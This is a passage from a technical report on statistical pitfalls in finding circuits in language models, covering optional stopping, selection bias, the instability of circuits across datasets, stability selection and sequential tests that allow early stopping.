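Each look reuses the data from earlier looks, so ten looks raise the error rate about as much as four independent tests would, and a hundred looks about as much as nine. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with 100 looks and found false positives in 37.6% of runs, almost exactly the 1969 figure.

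Pocock's figures assume equally spaced looks and a known variance, though he writes that other patterns give broadly similar results. The type of measurement can matter when the sample is small. For yes-or-no outcomes with a look after every observation, Ludbrook's table gives a false positive rate of only 5.5% after ten observations and 22.7% after 100. The first few looks can't produce a false positive, because even five identical outcomes in a row are not significant at the 5% level. Tracking whether the model picks the right name would therefore inflate the false positive rate less at first than tracking the logit difference.

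Setting the threshold higher than 1.96 standard errors also helps. Particle physicists conventionally claim a discovery only at five standard errors, and the formula above reaches five only when n has more than 116,000 digits. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) conclude that repeated looks do little harm at that threshold but can matter at lower ones.

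### From one head to a circuit

Suppose 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matter to a behaviour, the other 130 are idle, and the search finds all 14. If the search tests each head once at the 5% level, an average of 6.5 idle heads also pass. The circuit then has about 20 heads, and a third of them are false.

If the researcher instead takes up to ten looks at each head and keeps every head that is significant at any of them, each idle head has a 19% chance of entering the circuit. About 25 idle heads enter this way, so nearly two thirds of the circuit's 39 heads are false. The researcher could still truthfully write that every head passed a test at the 5% level.

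These shares are ratios of expected counts (6.5/20.5 and 25/39), while the FDR is the expected value of the ratio itself, which can differ. If the tests on different heads were independent, the difference would be small, with an FDR of about 31% for one look and 64% for ten. But all heads usually run on the same prompts, so one odd batch can push many of them past the threshold at once. In the extreme case, all 130 idle heads would pass or fail together. Ten looks would then give 130 false heads in 19% of searches and none in the rest. The expected number of false heads would still be 25, but the FDR would be only 17%, because most searches would contain no false heads.

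The example also assumes that each head has its own stopping point. A researcher might instead stop the whole experiment when one favourite head becomes significant. With ten looks, that head's error rate would rise to 19%. An idle head whose measurements are unrelated to the favourite's would keep its 5% error rate, because the decision to stop does not depend on its results.

When power is low, extra looks also give real heads more chances to pass. This example doesn't show that benefit because one look already finds all 14 real heads. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that peeking at data raises both the false positive rate and the power, so its net effect on how often findings replicate has to be calculated. Early stopping also saves computing time when every edge needs its own pass through the model. Tests based on e-values, which a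 later section explains, allow early stopping without the extra false positives.

### Optional stopping in other fields

Statisticians have long worried about optional stopping, which is deciding from the results so far whether to collect more data. In 1940, William Feller discussed whether it could explain some results of card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed sequential tests, whose error rates account for repeated looks at the data. Ludbrook writes that Wald could publish them only after the war, because they were useful for testing munitions and therefore secret.

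Armitage proposed such methods for medical trials in 1954 because, as he later explained in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (Armitage, 2013), the usual formulae for error rates apply to a single analysis and fail if researchers analyse accumulating data continuously. Most of this work was too mathematical for doctors. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson with the first version that clinicians could easily read, a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. McPherson explained that ten looks at the data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and he urged researchers to fix the number and timing of looks in the trial's protocol.

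Researchers were slow to change their practice. Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials. Although 34 had set the number of patients in advance, researchers in 33 of the 40 analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Pocock also shows how much results can change during a trial, using a comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the first look, after 25 patients, 21% responded to one combination and 45% to the other. At the third look, after 76 patients, the response rates were 45% and 47%. At the fifth and last, after 126 patients, they were 34% and 53%, a difference with a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant in a single planned analysis, but with five looks, the threshold at each look has to be 0.0158 to keep the overall error rate at 5%, so Pocock called the result interesting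 but inconclusive.

In 1998, drug regulators in the United States and Europe endorsed trial designs with preset rules for repeated looks at the data, but laboratories had no such oversight. Ludbrook says researchers were surprised when he objected to a common practice in which they guess how many experiments they need, find that the result is not quite significant, and add a few more until it is significant or they give up.

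*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) cites a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their data before deciding whether to collect more. Many of Simmons and colleagues' acquaintances believed this had a trivial effect, so they simulated experiments comparing two groups with no real difference between them. A researcher who tested after 20 observations per group, and added ten more if the result was not significant, got a false positive 7.7% of the time. The rate rose to 22% for a researcher who started with ten per group and tested again after every further observation, up to 50. Testing only after every 20 further observations still gave a rate of 12.7%.

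A/B tests on websites have the same problem on a larger scale. Companies compare two versions of a page and watch the result on a dashboard that updates as visitors arrive. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows a dashboard for a test of two identical versions. At one point the dashboard reported a significant difference, and anyone who had stopped the test then would have reported a false positive.

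Johari and colleagues also simulated a more cautious user, who stops only if the result is significant and the sample is large enough to detect an effect of the size observed so far. Both conditions depend on the same z-score, so adding the second only raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.8. By 10,000 observations, the false positive rate was still more than twice the intended 5%. Johari and colleagues think people are right to want to stop as soon as they have an answer, and that statistical methods should be adapted to allow this.

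It is less clear how common the practice is among circuit researchers, but the same arithmetic that applies to patients and web pages applies to any running average, including the average effect of a patched head.

Some statisticians don't think the stopping rule matters. They judge a hypothesis by how probable it makes the observed data, or by its Bayesian posterior probability, which combines this with a prior probability from before the experiment. Their conclusions are the same whatever the reason for stopping. Patra and Jha note that posterior probabilities are only as good as the model and the prior behind them. But an error rate describes how often a whole procedure goes wrong, and the stopping rule is part of the procedure, so anyone who reports an error rate for a circuit search has to take the stopping rule into account.

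### Searches that never add prompts

ACDC uses a fixed set of prompts and compares each edge with the threshold τ once. It doesn't keep adding prompts until an edge passes, so there is no optional stopping within a test. But ACDC selects edges by their measured effects, and some idle edges have large measured effects by chance.

An idle edge passes about 16% of the time when τ equals one standard error, as in the earlier example with 25 prompts. If τ and the standard error are both 0.01, about 159 of 1,000 idle edges would stay in the circuit after a single look.

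A researcher could combine the two problems by adding prompts until an edge's average effect exceeds τ. This produces fewer false edges than waiting for significance, because τ stays fixed while the noise in the average shrinks. The average effect of an idle edge settles towards zero, so if it has not passed 0.01 early on, it probably never will. If the average is roughly normal, checking again after each new prompt, even indefinitely, at most doubles the initial chance that an idle edge passes, from 16% to 32%. A significance test has no such limit, because the effect it requires shrinks along with the noise.

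### Changing the settings until the circuit is faithful

Each run of ACDC or EAP gives one circuit for one threshold or size. If that circuit is not faithful enough, the obvious next step is to try another setting, as Hanna and colleagues did when they extended their search to 2,000 edges.

Lowering the threshold far enough always works, because the full network has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. The cost is the number of idle edges that enter along the way. With 1,000 idle edges and a standard error of 0.01, as before, the expected numbers are:

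- at τ = 0.03, about 1 idle edge;
- at τ = 0.02, about 23;
- at τ = 0.01, about 159.

Suppose the circuit at τ = 0.02 misses its faithfulness target because it lacks a few real edges with effects of about 0.015. Lowering τ to 0.01 adds most of them, and the circuit reaches the target. It also adds about 136 more idle edges, which can't be detected from the faithfulness score because they don't change it.

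Other researchers try several settings and keep the smallest circuit that reaches the target. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, did this with an automated form of path patching on five tasks in GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts per task. Their method has two cutoffs. One requires a head's effect to stand out from the average by K standard deviations. The other ignores a group of heads unless at least one of their effects exceeds a minimum, ε. The team lists four values for each, allowing 16 combinations. They kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 75% of the full model's performance, or a compromise between performance and size if none did.

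K is not a significance threshold, because the standard deviation in the formula describes how much the measured effects differ from one another, not how much one head's effect would change with new prompts. A head can be two standard deviations above the average because of the particular 100 prompts used.

Choosing among 16 circuits also makes it easier to reach the target by luck. Suppose all 16 have a true faithfulness of 0.70, measured with a standard error of 0.03, and the target is 0.75. Each circuit has about a 5% chance of appearing to reach the target. If the 16 measurements were independent, the chance that at least one would appear to reach it is 54%. Circuits from neighbouring settings share many heads and run on the same prompts, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the chance is lower. If the scores rose and fell together exactly, the chance would stay at about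 5%.

The choice of circuit mattered for the rest of the study because Andersen and colleagues used the selected circuits as the ground truth for judging two pruning methods, which remove heads from a model to make it smaller. Each method kept about 86% of the ground-truth heads on average. If some ground-truth heads were false discoveries, a method that correctly removed them would score lower. On one task, a pruned circuit performed better than the ground-truth circuit despite missing some of its heads. The team took this as a sign that the ground truth may not be the only good circuit, or the smallest.

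### Repeating the whole search

The least formal kind of stopping is probably the hardest to correct for. Conmy and colleagues write that circuit researchers repeat their whole routine with a slightly different dataset or different units "until they are satisfied with the explanation of the circuit components". With ACDC, people still choose the dataset, metric and units, and decide when to stop.

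These choices can greatly change the result. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, ACDC did poorly on two small Tracr networks when it patched in values from corrupted prompts. When it patched in zeros instead, it recovered the correct circuit exactly, at any threshold above zero. On the indirect-object task, ACDC did worse with the logit difference as its metric than with the KL divergence, but on the Python documentation task it did well with the task's own metric. The team could check these results against known circuits. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to check against and may prefer the setup that gives the most convincing result.

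Let a be the chance that one search produces a convincing but false circuit. If K searches are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − a)^K

If a is 5%, the chance of at least one false circuit is 40% for ten independent searches and 64% for 20. When the searches share prompts and components, their errors tend to coincide, and the chance is closer to a. It can't exceed K × a for K searches, however correlated they are.

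Particle physicists call a similar problem the look-elsewhere effect. When they search for a particle of unknown mass, they test many possible masses and report the strongest signal. Neighbouring masses share much of the same data, so the physicists correct for the estimated number of effectively independent regions in the search, rather than for every mass they tried. At the mass where the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson, the signal was 5.9 standard errors above the background. Correcting for the full range of masses reduced this to the equivalent of 5.1 and raised the p-value by a factor of about 100.

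Grosso and colleagues point out that the size of the correction depends on what counts as "elsewhere". A graduate student might count the masses in one analysis, the head of a search programme might count all its analyses, and the director of a laboratory might count every analysis at every experiment. Similarly, a circuit researcher could correct for the edges in one search, every setting they tried, or every search in the project, including those left out of the paper. Grosso and colleagues recommend always stating what a corrected p-value covers.

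Each added choice also multiplies the number of possible analyses. Simmons and colleagues simulated four kinds of flexibility in experiments with no real effect. The false positive rate was 9.5% for a researcher who could choose between two outcome measures or their average, 7.7% with one optional extra batch of observations, 11.7% with an optional adjustment for gender, and 12.6% with the option to drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four combined, the rate was 61%, rather than the roughly 36% expected from four independent chances, because the researcher could try every version of one option with every version of the others. In a circuit search, two metrics, three datasets, two kinds of unit and four thresholds already allow 48 searches.

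Stopping when the researcher is satisfied is harder to correct for than stopping at a faithfulness target, because no one knows how often a false circuit would satisfy a given researcher. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from the physicist Luis Alvarez that suggests a way to find out. In it, a program called GAME mixed a researcher's real graph with a hundred graphs simulated from a smooth curve. The first researcher to try it picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own. One could similarly estimate how often false circuits satisfy a researcher by mixing a circuit from a trained network with circuits from randomised ones and asking the researcher which look convincing.

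Repeating a search is often reasonable, since the first dataset may mix two behaviours, or heads may be too coarse a unit to show the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues note that a clearly defined behaviour makes the circuit easier to interpret, and it can take several attempts to find that definition. But repeated searching can produce a false circuit when researchers use the same results to choose the setup and to support the final circuit. Testing the circuit on prompts that weren't used to choose the setup would be fairer. Language-model agents that run these searches can try far more setups than a person can, as a later section discusses.

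### Why selected effects are too large

Stopping and selection also distort the measured effect sizes in a circuit. A component can pass a threshold because its true effect is large, because noise raised the measurement, or both. A search that keeps only the components that pass therefore keeps more measurements raised by noise than lowered by it. This makes the average measured effect of the selected components too high, even if every measurement was unbiased before selection.

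The table shows this for edges with normally distributed noise, a standard error of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.01.

| True effect | Chance of passing | Average measured effect of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.018 |
| 0.02 | 84% | 0.023 |
| 0.03 | 98% | 0.031 |

The largest true effects are almost unaffected, because those edges pass regardless of noise. But an edge with a true effect of 0.01 appears 80% stronger than it is. Idle edges that pass have an average measured effect of 0.015, so they look much like weak real edges in the final circuit.

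Adding prompts until an effect is significant has the same result, especially when the researcher stops early. If a head's effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average effect must be at least 0.078 to be significant after 25 prompts, but only 0.039 after 100. A head with a true effect of 0.05 can therefore pass at 25 prompts only if its measured effect is more than one and a half times the true one. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance (2024)* warns that stopping a web test when a metric is positive and continuing when it is negative can make the test's results differ greatly from what happens afterwards.

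Medical trials provide evidence of this. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials, which found that statistically significant results exaggerated the treatment effect on average. The 95% confidence intervals for these results contained the true effect only about 90% of the time, instead of 95%.

Faithfulness scores are subject to the same bias. If the 16 circuits each have a true faithfulness of 0.70, and their measurements are independent with a standard error of 0.03, the highest score averages about 0.75. On new prompts, that circuit's score would fall back to about 0.70, even though neither the model nor the circuit has changed.

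The inflated effect can also mislead the next researcher. If someone tries to confirm the edge with a true effect of 0.01 but chooses the number of prompts based on its published effect of 0.018, they will run less than a third of the prompts they need, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The follow-up would then probably miss the edge and make it look like a false discovery, even though it is real.

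## How unstable are published circuits, and what do resampling checks guarantee?

A real edge can thus disappear when someone repeats a search. Several groups have measured how often the selected edges change, and others have used repetition to build methods with formal guarantees. This work measures how consistently a search selects a component, which does not establish whether the component has an effect.

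### Repeating the search on other prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the indirect-object, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks; in the last, the model chooses the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun.

In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact patching effect varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averages vary much less: over 100 prompts, the standard error would be about 5% of the mean for the exact effect, and 10% for an EAP score whose standard deviation equals its mean. Edges far above the cutoff should therefore stay in the circuit, and most changes to the circuit should come from edges close to the cutoff.

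The team used the bootstrap to see how whole circuits change. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so that in each one some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the full search on each dataset, mostly with EAP-IG at its default settings. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both.

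| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Llama, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
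| Llama-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two 20-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.561 share about 14 edges. The averages cover different sets of tasks. On the five model-task combinations that all three tests include, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only GPT-2 small's agreement circuit passes, and with the default search it consisted of a single edge. Many of the other circuits were also unfaithful. For example, the agreement circuits from Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on about 80% of prompts. The table is therefore better evidence about what EAP-IG returns by default than about circuits that researchers have carefully validated.

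Oddly, new datasets agree better than bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, because each prompt's chance of never being drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. The missing prompts should have little effect on an average, so they do not obviously explain the lower overlap. If a score has variance σ² across prompts, the difference between two bootstrap averages has a variance of about 2σ²/n, the same as for two new datasets of n prompts. This is why statisticians can use the bootstrap as a substitute for new data.

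On the indirect-object task, Llama-3.2-1B's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while circuits from new datasets disagreed on only 15%. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. The comparison does not establish this, because new datasets have sampling noise too. Something else probably differed between the two tests. The new datasets may have been larger, but the paper does not give their sizes.

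### Changing the method

Overlap can fall much further when researchers change the search method. For Greater-Than in Llama-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found 28 edges and another found 10. The versions combined scores across prompts differently and patched in different values. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, but had similar error rates, each disagreeing with the full model on about 20% of prompts.

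Part of this gap comes from the difference in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, a circuit of seven edges and one of 448 had an overlap of 0.016, the value that results when the larger circuit contains all seven. Overlap can therefore be very low simply because one search kept many more edges.

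The searches also tended to select the same edges. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared. The most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits, and 94 edges appeared in at least 30%.

The score of a finished circuit depends on the method as well. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

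- the units of the graph;
- whether to patch nodes, edges or whole paths;
- the replacement values;
- the token positions to patch;
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it;
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, no two of which had made the same six methodological choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their indirect-object circuit in terms of edges but tested it by patching nodes. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes of this kind often altered faithfulness considerably. They concluded that the faithfulness score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

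Makou and colleagues later measured the effect of one such choice, whether to use a lenient or a strict test. The lenient test leaves intact all outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, while the strict test leaves only the selected edges intact. The edges common to all their conditions were 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate under the lenient test, depending on the model.

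A good average score can also hide failures on ordinary prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For the indirect-object circuit, the KL divergence from the full model averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. The Greater-Than circuit did better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. The test was harder than the original ones because the corrupted prompt could mention a different object and place. Still, a circuit could fail on some prompts like this even if the search returned the same circuit every time.

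### Different circuits that do the same work

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their main task was copying. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model must then supply the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a control mix of all four.

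The team ran ACDC on five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they made three independent datasets, each with 1,050 prompts for the search and others held back for testing. They chose one threshold per model using the control mix and kept it for every condition, so threshold changes cannot explain the differences between circuits from different bands.

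Circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest, compared with 0.76 and 0.37 for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation was therefore already present when only the particular words changed. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet when the team tested a circuit on prompts from another dataset in its band, it was 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate as on its own dataset.

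They found that the edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Adding a band's extra edges raised accuracy on that band by 12 to 76 percentage points, and the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most three points. The extra edges therefore improved accuracy as a group, but little of the improvement was specific to rare or common words.

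The circuits had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band, which was statistically significant in all five models. The advantage disappeared when the team replaced activations with zeros, but this is weak evidence that it was an artefact, because the larger models barely worked after this change.

Makou and colleagues found no difference, so they tested whether their method could detect one. They trained small transformers that either copied from the prompt or recalled a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Separate experiments confirmed that six of these used different parts of the network for the two rules. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in networks built to have them. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, extra edges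 were again 94% to 99% as useful on other bands.

The team corrected their tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the FDR (explained in a later section). To test whether circuits had higher agreement on their own band, they reassigned the three band labels within each of three datasets, which can be done in 6³ = 216 ways. One model, Pythia-410M, had a significant advantage of 1.9 points. Its p-value of 1/216 was the smallest the test could give, and correcting for five models raised it to 0.023. But these corrections apply to comparisons between conditions, not to ACDC's choice of edges, so they do not limit the number of false edges in the 75 circuits.

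Many of the unstable edges were probably borderline. When the team ranked edges with EAP-IG, 59% to 84% of the edges found in only one band ranked outside the top N, where N is the number of edges in the circuit. Makou and colleagues caution that an edge missing from one circuit may still matter in another, since whether ACDC keeps an edge depends on which edges it has already removed. They could not determine how much of the variation came from noise in the search, from several small circuits fitting equally well, or from duplicate pathways in the model.

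They recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Suppose each search uses new prompts and an idle edge passes 16% of the time. It then passes at least two of three searches about 7% of the time, so the expected number of false edges among 1,000 idle ones falls from 159 to 68. In a real search, however, the rate at which idle edges pass is unknown.

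### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, found a way to limit false selections without knowing that number. Applied to attention heads, their method draws a random half of the prompts, runs the search, and repeats this many times. It keeps the heads that appear in at least a share π of the runs. The expected number of false selections, E(V), then satisfies

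E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

where p is the number of candidates and q is the average number that one run selects. With 144 heads, 20 selected per run and a cutoff of 0.9, the bound is 400 / (0.8 × 144), or about 3.5 false heads.

The reasoning is short:

1. One run selects 20 of 144 heads, or 14%. The method assumes that an idle head's chance is no higher than this.
2. Split the prompts into two halves with no prompts in common. The two searches are independent, so the chance that both select a given idle head is at most 0.14², or about 1.9%.
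3. A head that appears in 90% of runs is missing from 10% of them. Even if every miss falls in a different pair of halves, both halves select the head in at least 80% of pairs.
4. For an idle head, both halves do so in at most 1.9% of pairs on average. The chance that they do so in 80% or more is therefore at most 1.9/80, or 2.4%.
5. Across 144 heads, this gives at most 3.5 false selections on average.

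The argument adds up the chances for individual heads, so it holds even when all heads run on the same prompts and their errors coincide. But the bound limits the number of false discoveries, not their share of the final list, and it can be large compared with that list. As *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains, q also has to be large enough for the search to select every real component. To include all 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, each run would have to select at least 26, which raises the bound to 5.9. Keeping the bound below one would limit each run to ten heads. This is easier for edges, since a search that selects 150 of 32,491 has a bound of about 0.9.

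The theorem assumes that the search does better than random guessing and is equally likely to select any idle component. The second assumption is doubtful for neural networks, where some idle heads may have noisier effects than others and so be selected more often. If a search method consistently overrates an idle head and selects it in 95% of runs, stability selection keeps it.

In *Variable selection with error control* (2011), Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth removed both assumptions by changing what the theorem bounds. Their version limits how many components are kept despite a low chance of selection in any single run. This holds for any search method, but it does not guarantee that a component with a high chance of selection has an effect.

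*Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) describes Bolasso, a related method that draws bootstrap samples and keeps only what every sample selects. The formula does not directly apply to bootstrap circuits, because the argument above needs two halves that share no prompts, and two bootstrap samples usually share some. The formula also assumes that the number of prompts is fixed in advance, so it does not cover a researcher who adds prompts until a favourite head reaches 90%.

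### What Certified Circuits and CIRCUS prove

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, also run a search on many random subsets of a dataset, but they guarantee something different. Each run drops each prompt with a fixed probability, and the method counts how often each component appears over 1,000 runs. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the component appears in clearly more than a share τ of runs, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than a share τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

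The guarantee limits how much edits to the dataset can change the share of runs that include a component. If someone edits r prompts, a run with deletion rate d deletes all of them with probability dʳ, and then it gives the same circuit as before. The share can therefore change by at most 1 − dʳ. With a deletion rate of 0.99 and 50 edited prompts, this limit is 0.395, so a component that appeared in more than 90% of runs would still appear in more than half.

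According to the paper's theorem, even the certified decision stays the same. This would require the component to remain above 90%, but the proof shows only that it keeps its majority. If someone repeated the certification on the edited dataset, the method might abstain on that component.

Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts for their language tasks. With a deletion rate of 0.99, a run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of random deletions would leave none. The certificate covers 50 edits, a large number for a dataset of this size, but it describes what the search finds in tiny samples. That may differ from what the search finds in all 100 prompts together.

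The stated 99.9% confidence accounts only for the uncertainty in estimating the shares from 1,000 random runs, with a Bonferroni correction across components. It does not account for the chance that the 100 prompts were unrepresentative, and it does not apply to a component's mean effect.

The certified circuits performed well. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used 1% of the model's edges and the ordinary EAP-IG circuit used 4%, and both answered every test prompt correctly. But the team tried nine combinations of deletion rate and τ and reported the most accurate, choosing the smaller circuit in ties. Savings in edges selected this way tend to shrink on new data.

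*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the pruning thresholds instead of the prompts. It prunes the attribution graph for one prompt with several combinations of node and edge thresholds and keeps the edges that survive every time. In one analysis with three settings, 2.5% of the edges survived all three and 73% survived only one.

If each setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the edges that survive all of them are just the strictest setting's circuit. Parekh avoids this by pairing strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and vice versa. With nine such settings, the surviving edges differed from each setting's own circuit on 42 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

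To test the circuits, Parekh replaced their nodes' activations with values from a prompt with a different answer. On 20 prompts, this moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence, so the surviving nodes matter as a group. But surviving every threshold partly reflects having a large weight. In an analysis with 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived one. Parekh states that the method has no formal FDR guarantee because the thresholds are a chosen list, not random samples of data.

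### Stable errors and unstable truths

A circuit can be unstable without containing any false edges. Suppose 40 edges have real effects, well above the δ that defines a false discovery. Twenty are far above the search's cutoff and always appear, and the other 20 are exactly at the cutoff, so each appears half the time. Two independent searches share about 25 of the roughly 35 edges that appear in either, an overlap of about 0.71, which is below the bar of 0.8.

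False edges can also be stable. Among 32,000 idle edges, about 43 will by chance have a measured effect at least three standard errors above zero. If the cutoff is two standard errors, an edge measured at exactly three would reappear in about 84% of bootstrap samples, because every sample is drawn from the prompts that produced the chance result. Testing on held-out prompts would show that most of these edges are false. It would not help if the search method consistently overestimated an edge's effect or the corruption made the test measure the wrong thing, because the error would recur on every new dataset.

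Counting false claims where the truth is known is more informative. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, did this for GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture. They took 14 influential heads and computed how well each of the 16,384 possible subsets carried the answer across 2,048 prompt pairs. They then checked what a researcher would conclude from fewer prompts. When the best subset's true score fell just short of the required score, relying only on the scores measured with 100 prompts led to a false claim 38% of the time. With so many subsets, one often exceeded the requirement by luck.

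That error comes from choosing among candidates with a preset number of prompts, without early stopping. Méloux and colleagues and Makou and colleagues also fixed their datasets before each search, so optional stopping within a search cannot explain the instability they found. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) observes that researchers often check an evaluation after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions and then decide whether to continue. It proposes intervals that remain valid under these repeated checks, but they cannot measure how many false edges early stopping has already added to published circuits.

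To measure that share, someone would have to run the same search on the same network twice, once with a preset number of prompts and once with a rule that stops when the results look good, then compare how many selected edges have no real effect on a much larger sample. None of these studies made that comparison. The increase from 5% to 19% after ten looks is well established for a single test, but how much it contributes to the errors in published circuits is still unknown.

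## How can one patching test be watched as it runs without losing its guarantee?

Several kinds of test let researchers look at the results repeatedly while holding the false positive rate at 5%, so future circuit searches can stop early without producing extra false positives. Older tests of this kind need a schedule of looks or a precise model of the data, while tests based on betting need only a lower and an upper limit for the scores. Each guarantee covers only one test of one component, chosen before the test begins.

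### Planned looks

A group-sequential design fixes the number and timing of the looks in advance and raises the threshold so that the extra looks don't increase the overall false-positive rate. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look, which for five looks is a z-score of 2.41 instead of 1.96. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's version, also common, starts at 4.56 at the first of five looks and falls in steps to 2.04 at the last. It seldom stops a test very early, but its final threshold is close to that of a test with a single look. To keep 80% power, a researcher has to allow for about 23% more prompts with Pocock's thresholds and about 3% more with O'Brien and Fleming's.

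Alpha spending, which Grosso and colleagues list among the standard corrections, removes the need for a fixed schedule of looks. It divides the significance level, α, among the looks as data arrive. Suppose a researcher plans at most 500 prompts and decides to spread the 5% evenly over them. A first look after 100 prompts may use 1%, so the z-score has to exceed 2.58. If the next look comes after 250 prompts, the total allowed by then is 2.5%, which leaves 1.5% for this look. The researcher then sets the threshold so that an idle head has a 1.5% chance of passing now without having passed before.

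The researcher still has to decide when to look without regard to the results, and the budget runs out at 500 prompts. If a head narrowly misses the last threshold, adding another 50 prompts would break the guarantee.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, does not fix the sample size in advance. It compares two precise hypotheses using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one than under the other. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, illustrate the test with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time.

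The same numbers work for patching if the researcher records only whether patching a component lowers the logit difference. Under the null hypothesis this happens on half the prompts, and under the alternative on 60%. Each prompt where the difference falls multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and every other prompt multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The researcher claims an effect if the ratio reaches 20, stops without claiming one if it falls to 0.05, and otherwise runs another prompt. These limits keep the chances of a false positive and of a miss each at 5% or less.

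A test with a preset sample needs 280 observations for the same error rates. In Ramdas and Wang's simulations, Wald's test needed an average of 138 when the null hypothesis was true and 139 when the alternative was. It averaged 76 observations for a stronger effect, a rate of 65%, and 235 for a rate of 55%, halfway between the hypotheses. A single run can last longer than 280 observations, but Wald proved that no test with error rates as low has a smaller average sample under either hypothesis. Stopping early on idle components is useful in a circuit search, where most candidates are probably idle.

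However, the researcher has to know how probable each result is under both hypotheses. That is easy for a yes-or-no outcome, but nobody knows how the size of a patching effect is distributed across prompts. Recording only the direction of each effect avoids this problem, but the test then measures how often the effect goes in one direction instead of its mean. A component that lowers the logit difference slightly on 60% of prompts and raises it a lot on the other 40% passes this test, although it raises the difference on average.

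### Betting against the null hypothesis

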